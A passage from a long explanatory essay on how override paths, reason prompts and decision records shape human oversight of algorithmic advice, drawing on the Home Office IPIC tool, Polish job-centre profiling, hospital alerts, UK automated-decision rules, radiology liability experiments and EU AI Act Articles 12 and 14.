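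Nobody on a ward makes this calculation. The model also holds p fixed from before the user starts the form, but the point of asking for a reason is often to make the user check again and change their mind. The model is therefore most useful where a form adds effort without prompting the user to look at the evidence again.

### Rejecting a recommendation in IPIC

The Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) applies fixed rules rather than machine learning to immigration records and recommends the next step in a case, such as preparing someone's removal from the UK or having them report to the authorities digitally. A caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

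A caseworker can accept a recommendation without giving a reason. To reject one, they must choose an answer to the question "why do you want to reject this case" from a drop-down menu. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls this a justification, although adding a written explanation is optional. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, and under some of the rules one option is to escalate the case to a manager.

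Privacy International argues that this difference is a "design nudge" that encourages caseworkers to approve recommendations without scrutiny. It also objects to the time limits, which under several sets of rules give caseworkers five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

The time limits are a less convincing nudge than the menu, because having longer to undo a rejection could make a nervous caseworker more willing to reject. But the limits are still the wrong way round for the person whose case it is, since staff have less time to correct the mistake that leads to enforcement.

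Choosing a reason from the menu takes little effort. The Home Office redacted most of the options before releasing the training guides, but one is "reason not listed", and an internal evaluation found that users chose it disproportionately often. Most of the effort may come from the other steps. Someone who rejects a recommendation must also update other Home Office systems, or IPIC may recommend the same person again. Someone who accepts one also has more to do, such as setting the person up on the reporting system under the digital reporting rules. Over the whole task, accepting could take longer than rejecting, though the sources give no timings for either. If it does, d would be negative and the model would predict too many rejections.

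The Home Office set out its position before the complaint, when Privacy International was trying to obtain documents about the tool. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, it said that:

- IPIC only makes recommendations, and a member of staff considers each one;
- it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations;
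- it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject;
- an accepted action doesn't happen until someone enters it in the core casework systems.

The Commissioner accepted this account, but was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, not whether caseworkers' reviews were adequate.

The statement about targets also does not cover targets for the number of cases processed. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* mentions "punishing targets and casework backlogs". A caseload target would encourage users to choose whichever response is quicker, even if nobody had a target for acceptances.

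The same internal evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. The extra effort of rejecting a recommendation could explain the increase, but so could better suggestions than the old process produced. Rejecting requires a reason under every set of rules, so there is no version without the menu to compare. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents people affected, says in Privacy International's press release that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The design allows this, so an outsider can't tell whether an official considered a recommendation carefully before accepting it.

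The ICO has published no finding on the complaint. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported an investigation but quoted no statement from the ICO, and Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. The most recent relevant step was in March 2026, when the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) promised conclusions later in the year about automated decisions in central government, but did not mention IPIC.

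The ICO has also reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, a border watchlist called Helios. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes staff who could no longer get wrong entries corrected and had no proper way to report them. In October 2025, the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form. By March 2026, staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Reporting an error differs from overriding advice, but these figures show how many objections can go unrecorded when objecting is difficult. A low rejection rate in IPIC would therefore be poor evidence that its recommendations were sound.

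### One override in 100 in Polish job centres

An override rate is available for Poland, where the government introduced a scoring system in 2014 in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About 30% of people were assigned to the third profile, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered them little.

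Clerks formally had the final say. They could reject the computer's result, but they had to type a justification, and early statistics showed that they rejected it in just under one case in 100.

According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks rarely overrode the result because most lacked the time to consider it in detail, and because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry also wanted decisions to be more uniform, which is hard to reconcile with inviting clerks to depart from the result. AlgorithmWatch doesn't mention the effort of typing a justification, but that explanation would also fit the model. The clerk wouldn't lose any training or benefits because of a wrong profile, so L may have been low, and even a short justification could then push the threshold close to 1.

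The model treats fear as a penalty that applies only when a clerk wrongly rejects a recommendation, since a clerk who wrongly accepts one can blame the computer. For the clerk with L at 20 and d at 4, adding a penalty of 20 for a wrong override raises the threshold from 0.6 to 44/60, or 0.73. Removing the typing would lower it only to 0.67, while removing the penalty would bring it back to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an office could remove the text box and still see very few overrides.

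A clerk who lacks the time to examine a result has no estimate of p and accepts the result no matter how easy it is to refuse.

Job centres were dissatisfied with profiling despite the clerks' silence. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of them called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The override rate may also have missed some resistance. Clerks recorded interview answers by choosing from lists, with 22 options for a person's main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked a different option, and the statistics would have shown an accepted result.

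Appeals could do little to correct mistakes either. The law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the system had reached their profile, to challenge the profile or to demand a human decision. Many still complained through the administrative courts and agencies. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

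### Making both responses cost the same

The obvious remedy is to make accepting and rejecting a recommendation take the same effort, which a designer can do by asking for a reason in both cases or in neither. Then d is zero and the user's threshold falls to 0.5, whatever the value of L.

Requiring a reason for acceptances as well as overrides takes a lot of time when acceptances are common. If an IPIC caseworker accepted 54 recommendations a day, ten seconds of explanation for each would take nine minutes. That is acceptable when the decision could lead to someone's detention, but it would be absurd for drug alerts. Requiring reasons for acceptances would also produce a lot of filler, as requiring them for overrides already does.

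A better design has users do the work before they accept or reject the recommendation. The caseworker could first record which barriers to removal and which signs of vulnerability they had checked, and only then see two equal buttons for accepting or rejecting it. Because both choices require the same work, the work can't favour either one, and it directs the caseworker's attention to the file instead of to finding an excuse. The antibiotic tool could show the three kidney results and have the doctor tick those she considers reliable before she accepts or rejects the dose.

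Giving users equal accept and reject buttons isn't enough if one choice creates more work than the other. If staff who reject an IPIC recommendation have to update two other systems, the software should make those updates for them. The Home Office could also swap the time limits, so that staff have 20 days to withdraw an acceptance that hasn't yet led to action.

Another option is to ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, but this helps only a little if nobody reads the answers. Suppose giving a reason takes 4 units of effort, and the software requests one for every rejection and for one acceptance in ten. The average extra effort of rejecting rather than accepting falls from 4 to 3.6, and with L at 5 the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.86.

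The sample becomes useful when a reviewer reads the reasons, checks the files and talks to the staff concerned. Accepting bad advice then has consequences for the user. If that raised the penalty for a wrong acceptance from 5 to 10, the threshold would fall to 8.6/15, or about 0.57. IPIC already has part of this review process. Under one set of rules, officials examine a selection of cases and can overturn them, but they have no reasons to read for the acceptances.

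A clerk who fears a supervisor needs protection instead. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone for an override that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Staff will find the promise easier to believe if reviewers examine acceptances and overrides at the same rate and ask the same questions about both. The promise shouldn't cover a doctor who dismisses an allergy warning without reading it, but it should cover the antibiotic doctor even if the repeat test had confirmed the abnormal result, because two earlier normal results gave her good reason to doubt it.

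The evidence that unequal effort changes decisions is stronger than the evidence that equal effort improves them. The justification prompt in the large antibiotic trial reduced prescribing, but it did more than add effort, so the trial can't show the effect of effort alone. The trial also didn't test removing an existing burden. An agency that makes accepting and overriding a recommendation take equal effort should introduce the change in some offices before others and compare their decisions.

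### When easy overrides waste good advice

Hospitals make recommendations harder to override because users can be confidently wrong. If refusing takes one click, they may dismiss advice that would have prevented harm.

Another invented example shows when it helps to make overrides harder. A hospital's tool gives 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. With one-click overrides, users reject 30 recommendations, nine wrong and 21 good. The hospital then asks for a written reason, and rejections fall to ten.

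| What users do | Wrong advice rejected | Good advice rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Override with one click | 9 | 21 | 22 |
| Write a reason, and drop their weakest objections | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Write a reason, and drop objections because they are busy | 3 | 7 | 14 |

If users give up their weakest objections, the form works very well. If they give up whichever objections arise on a busy afternoon, the form still beats one-click overrides, but the hospital would have done better to allow no overrides. So the objection to friction is sometimes right, and the case for friction depends on whether it separates good doubts from bad ones. Asking for a fact does this better than asking for effort, such as queuing for a supervisor's approval, which delays everyone equally. A doctor with a real reason to doubt a result can write "two earlier results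 normal" in a few seconds, while one who is merely irritated has nothing to write.

Making overrides harder is also a poor way to deal with bad recommendations. Doctors in the two Riyadh hospitals overrode nearly all their alerts, even though each override required a menu choice. Most of those alerts concerned duplicate drugs, including harmless combinations of tablets, so a harder override would mostly have given doctors more work because of the software's mistakes.

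A doctor should be able to override the dosing tool's recommendation with one click and one line of text, because the tool relies on a single laboratory value that may be wrong, and the doctor is the person best placed to notice. The same hospital could reasonably block an order for a drug that has already caused the patient a life-threatening allergic reaction. But it would need someone who can release the block at any hour, and someone else who checks each week which patients had to wait.

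## Whether an override path keeps the professional accountable

Organisations that use decision-support tools tend to answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office gave this answer about IPIC, and Polish job centres could have given it too, because their clerks formally had the final say. The answer relies on professional accountability, which is a professional's duty to explain a decision to others and bear consequences for it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

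1. People answer for a decision only if they could have decided otherwise.
2. An override path gives them that power.
3. The decision record shows that they used their judgement.
4. So the path and the record together keep them accountable.

Premise 1 is close to common sense. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) starts from a similar idea, that people are causally responsible for an outcome only if they have some control over the system and the result. But philosophers dispute the premise. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for a choice even when something would have stopped them from choosing differently, as long as it played no part in what they did. For example, a doctor might check the kidney results, agree with the tool and halve the dose, unaware that the software would have blocked a refusal. She would still owe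 the patient an explanation, because she chose the dose for her own reasons. If Frankfurt is right, accountability depends less on the override button than on whether the doctor used her judgement, which is the subject of premise 3.

The argument also has a gap, because "only if" makes the power to decide otherwise necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Someone who had that power may still be one of several people who should answer for the result. So even if all three premises are true, they establish at most that the professional answers for their own part in it.

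### Power on paper and power in practice

UK data-protection law has a test directly relevant to premise 2. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. If such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must offer safeguards, such as a way to contest it. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the current rules to 5 February 2026.

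*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from the UK regulator, the ICO, explains the test and lists five things a human reviewer should do or have. An override button supplies only some of them. The right-hand column below applies the list to a hiring manager in one of the regulator's case studies, whose software marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

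| What the draft expects of a reviewer | Does an override button supply it? | The manager and a red candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the decision while it can still change | No | Only glances at it |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority to change it | Only if the employer grants them | Apparently yes |
| Has the training to understand the system and its limits | No | Knows to review every score; the case study doesn't mention other training |
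| Takes the relevant data into account | No | No |

The manager could have overridden the rejection of any red candidate, yet the regulator concludes that the rejections were solely automated. Premise 2 is therefore true of this manager only in a limited sense. The same manager, using the same screen, was meaningfully involved in the decisions about green candidates.

The case study comes from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment that the regulator published alongside the draft. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making them. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely. It contrasts the manager with a meaningfully involved recruiter, who reviews every candidate's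 score, profile and answers, and can also consult CVs, before deciding.

The findings draw on more than 30 employers who took part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but the sample is too small and selective to establish how common it is. The findings do cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. In a survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, an answer the hiring manager's employer could also have given.

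The five criteria aren't final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. An employer could therefore dispute a particular criterion, but the law already requires meaningful involvement.

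The regulator says an employer can either make sure that somebody properly considers every candidate, or admit that the software rejects people and provide the safeguards. A busy manager might think it sensible to glance at red candidates, because if the score is reliable, there is little to gain from carefully reading 240 hopeless applications. But the second option may be better for a red candidate than a glance, because it includes the right to ask for a human to look again.

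Time also limits the manager's power to overrule the software. Suppose 400 people apply, and the software marks 60 green, 100 amber and 240 red. Reading an application properly takes five minutes, and the manager has two working days, or 15 hours. The green and amber applications alone would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, leaving 100 minutes for the red ones, or 25 seconds each. The manager would have time to read any one red application properly and overrule its score, but not to do this for all 240. Any candidate who complains can still be told, truthfully, that the manager was free to read their application.

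Fear can also remove a reviewer's power to override. One reason Polish clerks rarely rejected a profile was that they worried about their supervisors' reaction. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the regulator's view that reviewers need authority to override an AI system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. Formally granting the authority does not create that confidence, which depends on what happened to the last person who overrode the system.

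### What a click proves

Under Premise 3, the record counts as evidence of judgement. But a record may contain only a click, and how much that click proves depends on how likely people are to make the same click when they aren't paying attention.

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. Users check 60 carefully, including six of the ten wrong ones, and accept the other 40 without looking. Of the 60 they check, they accept the 54 right ones and reject the six wrong ones. The record then contains 94 acceptances, of which 54, or 57%, followed a check. Users checked 60% of all recommendations, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from an acceptance about whether the user checked. If anything, it slightly lowers the probability that the user did. A rejection is stronger evidence of a check, because all six rejections followed one.

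With many drug alerts, the routine response is to dismiss them rather than act on them. If 90 alerts in 100 are pointless and doctors dismiss 40 without reading them, the same arithmetic gives 94 dismissals, of which 57% followed a check. Acting on an alert is then the unusual response and the one that suggests attention. Premise 3 is therefore weakest for whichever response is routine, which is also the response that makes up most of the record.

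A written reason can prove more if it contains something the user could have learned only by checking. The antibiotic doctor wrote "two earlier results normal", and the pop-up didn't show those results, so she must have looked them up or remembered them. Writing "clinical judgement" would have proved nothing, and neither would a fluent reason that a language model had drafted from the chart, because the model could have found the earlier results without her.

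Time on screen is weak evidence that somebody read a file, but it can show that they didn't. A manager who rejected 240 people in four minutes can't have read their answers.

For acceptances, the best evidence is a first judgement recorded before the advice appeared. If the manager had rated a random tenth of the candidates without seeing the colours, an auditor could compare those ratings with the scores and the final decisions. The comparison would also give the employer evidence that the manager genuinely assessed the system's output. The regulator's 2019 view, as Data Protection Report summarises it, was that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate such assessment. An employer with only a record of clicks would lack that evidence even if its managers were conscientious. The new draft also tells organisations to record how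 the human was involved, which a name and a time don't adequately show.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose a fault in the scoring software had marked a strong candidate red. The record contains the manager's name, a time and the word "rejected". It probably doesn't contain how many applications the manager had to review that day, so an investigator who relies on it will investigate the manager first.

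Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame can fall on a person who had limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in industry, explains in its account of her work that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

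An override path can turn the manager into a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the software's decision. The manager could otherwise say that the software rejected the candidate, but with an override button, they are the person who could have stepped in and didn't. The employer has paid only for the button, which costs much less than the 20 hours of reading that the red applications would need.

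*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties a person's job assigns to them, from causal responsibility, how much their actions contributed to the outcome. Someone with role responsibility and the authority to act can still have little causal responsibility. The manager had role responsibility for all 240 red rejections, but if the manager would have confirmed whatever colour the software showed, their causal contribution to each one was close to zero. A job description is therefore poor evidence of who caused a result, though this doesn't excuse a manager who had plenty of time to read and chose not to.

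Neither a user's nor an observer's account of who was responsible for an outcome can simply be taken at face value. In Douer and Meyer's (2022) laboratory study, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one member of each pair did a decision task with help from an automated system while the other watched. The two roles gave broadly similar assessments of the person, the system and their shares of responsibility, but observers took too little account of how capable the system was when they judged the user's share. Douer and Meyer warn that managers could blame users for bad outcomes when the users had been right to trust the system. Users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations.

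The remedy that Douer and Meyer suggest is to show both sides how well the system performs and how much the human contributes. An employer can go further and keep records of its own decisions next to the manager's. For the invented hiring round, they might look like this:

| Entry | What the record contains | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 400 applications for one manager | Head of recruitment |
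| Time allowed | Two working days | Head of recruitment |
| Tool's error rate | Of 200 red candidates whom reviewers assessed without seeing the colour, 14 deserved an interview | Whoever approved the tool |
| Instructions | "Review all scores" | Training lead |
| The decision | Rejected after 25 seconds, answers not opened | The manager |

An investigator can estimate from these entries that about 17 of the 240 red candidates deserved an interview, given an error rate of 14 in 200 (7%). The head of recruitment could have made the same estimate before the manager opened the first application. The manager could not have followed the instruction to review all scores in the time available, and somebody else set both the instruction and the time limit.

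Extending the record to the organisation also fits research on automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to users, technical design and organisations, so a record of only the user's clicks covers one of the three sources.

One reasonable objection is that users could misuse the workload entry by claiming they had no time when they did. But the entry can be checked against the log, unlike an excuse made from memory. Another worry is that if four people share responsibility, nobody is responsible. For that reason, each row needs a name, and the last row still has the manager's. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems may weaken users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. A manager who reads that workload is the head of recruitment's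 problem might stop opening red applications.

The most serious difficulty is that the employer writes these entries and has a motive to leave them out, because they are the ones most likely to embarrass it. Few organisations will record that they gave somebody 25 seconds per applicant unless a regulator, a union or an insurer insists.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Whether a record protects a professional depends partly on who is judging. In two American experiments, members of the public judged a radiologist who had made a serious mistake while using AI.

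Bernstein and colleagues published the first in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the design. The 1,334 participants read about two malpractice cases, one in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one in which a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, the reported results include these:

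| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI had also found nothing, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case. Compared with missing a bleed without any AI, missing one that the AI had found was much worse for the radiologist, and missing one that the AI also missed was slightly better. This gives professionals who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to agree with the AI.

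The error rate made a large difference. Bernstein thinks people assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the third row, where the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps those participants concluded that if a tool with a known record could miss the bleed, a competent human could too. Either way, the record should include the tool's error rate, and the hospital is the one that can add it.

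The second experiment appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026 and used the brain-bleed case again. The details are in the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. The AI correctly flagged a 50-year-old patient's scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

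Of the participants who read about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) who read about two. The counts give a difference of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 53% is also close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when nobody mentioned AI, which suggests that a second reading removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI.

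Jurors in the experiment may have been impressed that the radiologist looked twice, or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If looking twice is what matters, a radiologist could do both readings after seeing the AI's result and be equally protected from blame. A third version of the experiment, with both readings after the AI's result, would show which explanation is right.

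Both experiments asked individuals to judge a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the patient and argue with each other, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as odds of losing a lawsuit. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy. The researchers also told participants that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, whereas a real jury would have to believe the radiologist or find it in the record. Recording a first judgement exposes a professional who later drops a correct answer, but in a case like this it would be the best evidence for the defence.

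Patients may be harmed even if no case reaches court. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to do it. Patients then face follow-up tests and anxiety. Even when the software allows an override, fear of what a lawyer will do with the record can deter a professional from using it.

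### If the repeat test had proved the antibiotic doctor wrong

In the antibiotic case, the repeat creatinine came back normal and the doctor's override looked right. Suppose instead that it comes back at 164, which means the first result was real, the patient's kidneys are failing and the tool was right. Doctor B halves the dose at 11:32. The antibiotic is due every eight hours, so the patient has received at most one full dose too many, but suppose they are harmed and complain.

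With only the four log lines, Doctor A would appear to have dismissed a correct warning.

The full decision record is better for her, but it also gives the other side more evidence. It shows that she knew about two normal results the tool hadn't read, that she ordered a test to settle the question, and that the answer arrived in under three hours. It also shows that the software displayed "high confidence" and that she suspected a mix-up, a very rare event. A lawyer could ask why she didn't phone the laboratory, or give half a dose until the result arrived.

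The record counts against the professional if the reviewer asks whether her decision turned out well, but it is her best defence if the reviewer asks whether the decision was reasonable at 08:44, because nothing else preserves what she knew then. People find it hard to keep these questions apart, because once they know how something ended, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

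A little arithmetic shows how unfair this can be. Suppose, as before, that an undertreated infection is three times as bad as a few hours of drug build-up, so their costs are 30 and 10, and ignore the effort of overriding. If the doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that the result is wrong, her options have these expected costs:

- Keep the full dose: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Halve the dose: 0.4 × 30 = 12

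Keeping the full dose is clearly the better choice. But if the professional's estimate is accurate, the repeat test will show that she was wrong in six out of ten such cases. A hospital that judged each case by its result would reprimand her for most of these decisions, even though they were good ones.

The hospital can reduce hindsight bias by having reviewers first read the entries up to 08:46 and write down whether they would have done the same. They would then see the repeat result. This takes almost no extra work if the outcome is a separate entry, as it should be. It won't work perfectly, since reviewers know that cases usually reach them because something went wrong, but mixing in some overrides that ended well would help.

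Her 40% estimate also has to be defensible. If reviewers think that no competent doctor could have put the chance of a wrong result above 5%, the costs become 9.5 for the full dose and 1.5 for the half dose, and the override was a bad decision even if the repeat test had come back normal. The record that protects professionals when a reasonable decision turns out badly therefore also exposes unreasonable decisions that happened to turn out well. That seems right, although few hospitals review an override when the patient did well.

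The same hospital should consider what would have happened if the doctor had accepted the tool's advice to halve the dose. If the first result had belonged to somebody else, the lower dose would have undertreated the infection, but she could have pointed to the tool's advice and nobody would have asked for her reasons. In the first jury experiment, half the participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI were both wrong, compared with nearly three-quarters when only the radiologist was wrong. Requiring reasons only from professionals who disagree with the tool makes this imbalance worse, because those who accept bad advice don't have to explain their decision.

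### Whether accountability makes people check

Employers want accountability to make people check the advice before they accept it. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Much of the early work used flight simulations. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to track a target, watch a map and respond to gauges. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when to act. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges never were. Six times, the aid gave instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed them 3.92 times on average. The aid also failed to flag six other events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Still, the aid was right 94% of the time, and across all 100 events the students who had it averaged 88.67 correct responses, against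 83.68 for those who didn't.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability in a similar task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Supporters of accountability usually cite this finding.

The effect of accountability didn't carry over to professionals. When the same group of researchers had airline-type pilots fly simulated scenarios with automation failures, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more often and made fewer errors. But that feeling wasn't randomly assigned, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. One explanation for the null result is that pilots already answer for their decisions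 every working day, so a researcher's instruction adds little. If so, the same probably applies to doctors. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that weren't there, which is another reason to prefer a record made at the time to an honest recollection.

What people are accountable for may matter more than whether they are accountable. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in a forecasting tournament that ran for almost ten months and had 1,850 participants. They estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. All had the same training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

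- **Outcome:** only the accuracy of their forecasts counted.
- **Process:** only the quality of their method counted. Half of the score came from behaviour such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they cited, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.
- **Hybrid:** both counted equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome-accountability group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process-accountability group 0.33. So people who had to justify their reasoning were less accurate than people who were judged only on their accuracy.

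A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41. That comparison is weaker because these forecasters used a different platform and had neither training nor feedback. The lack of training doesn't seem to explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27. The lack of feedback might, because people who never learn how they did have little chance to improve.

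The tournament is weak grounds for hospitals to drop reasons and judge doctors by results. It had 137 questions with clear answers, so luck largely evened out, and the participants kept learning how they had done. The antibiotic doctor may override a dosing tool a few times a month, often without finding out who was right. Process accountability also made people better at sharing what they knew, which matters on a ward. Readers of the forecasters' written reasons improved their own forecasts more when the writers were accountable for process. The doctor's note helps the colleague who takes over in the same way.

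Process and outcome accountability therefore suit different uses of the record. For a single override, the reviewer should judge the process, because one outcome depends too much on luck. Over several hundred decisions, a hospital can assess whether a team's overrides led to better outcomes than the tool's advice would have. A process score based on easily counted things, such as the length of reasons or the number of files opened, would be a poor substitute for either, because rewarding those things would encourage staff to write longer reasons and open more files.

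Money, a cruder incentive, had a limited effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the later experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

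In the third set-up, participants could ask for the AI's advice, and a reminder of the stakes appeared before every question. Those playing for money asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those who weren't. They got 16% of answers right instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. But most of the damage from having access to the AI remained, since people playing for money without it declined 41% of the time and got 27% right.

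The last experiment is closer to a hospital pop-up, because the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it. Having something to lose doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%. But these participants declined to answer only 7% of the time when they saw the advice, compared with 39% when they didn't. The design exaggerates the harm an ordinary tool would do, because Marcoccia and colleagues made sure the advice was bad in order to isolate its effect. A ten-cent bonus is also a much smaller stake than a malpractice claim or a duty to a patient.

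Still, the result adds to the case for letting users defer a decision. The participants mostly needed to say that they didn't know, and the advice made them stop saying so. If a doctor is unsure about a dose and waits for a repeat test before deciding, the hospital should count that as a proper response to the advice.

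## What the law requires to be recorded

What a decision record contains depends partly on what the law makes organisations keep, because an employer that gives a manager 25 seconds per applicant has good reason not to write that down. The European Union, Canada and California all regulate software that only advises. Most of the records they require are about the system, with very little about the person who used it, and none has a general rule that professionals must record why they followed or rejected the advice.

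### Logging, oversight and reasons

Organisations often confuse three legal duties: to log what the system does, to enable a person to oversee it, and to give reasons to the person affected. An organisation can meet any one of them and fail the other two.

A hospital that stored only the four log lines from the antibiotic case would have a record of the system's activity. But it couldn't use them to show whether the doctor was able to judge the advice, or to tell a patient why the full dose continued.

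Trained users with enough time and a working "reject" button can exercise real oversight even if the tool stores nothing about what they did. The UK test of meaningful human involvement also concerns oversight, and a record is only evidence that the test was met.

An employer can also send a rejected candidate a clear letter explaining the software's role and the main reasons for the decision, without a log to check it against. The letter may be accurate, or someone may have written it after the complaint arrived.

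### Four articles of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and migration control. Others are products, or safety parts of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the antibiotic case, the hospital is the deployer.

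**Article 12** of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. Reconstructing one person's decision isn't one of these purposes, which helps explain why the logs often can't be used for it.

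Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For any other high-risk tool, including one that ranks job applicants, Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to name anyone.

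The European Commission's **Article 14**, on oversight, requires providers to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and decide in any situation to "disregard, override or reverse" that output. It doesn't require anyone to record such a decision. Article 14 also sets out the verification that Article 12 refers to, in which at least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

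Overseers must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual does this, but awareness alone wouldn't have given the hiring manager more time. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. It also criticises the Act's focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

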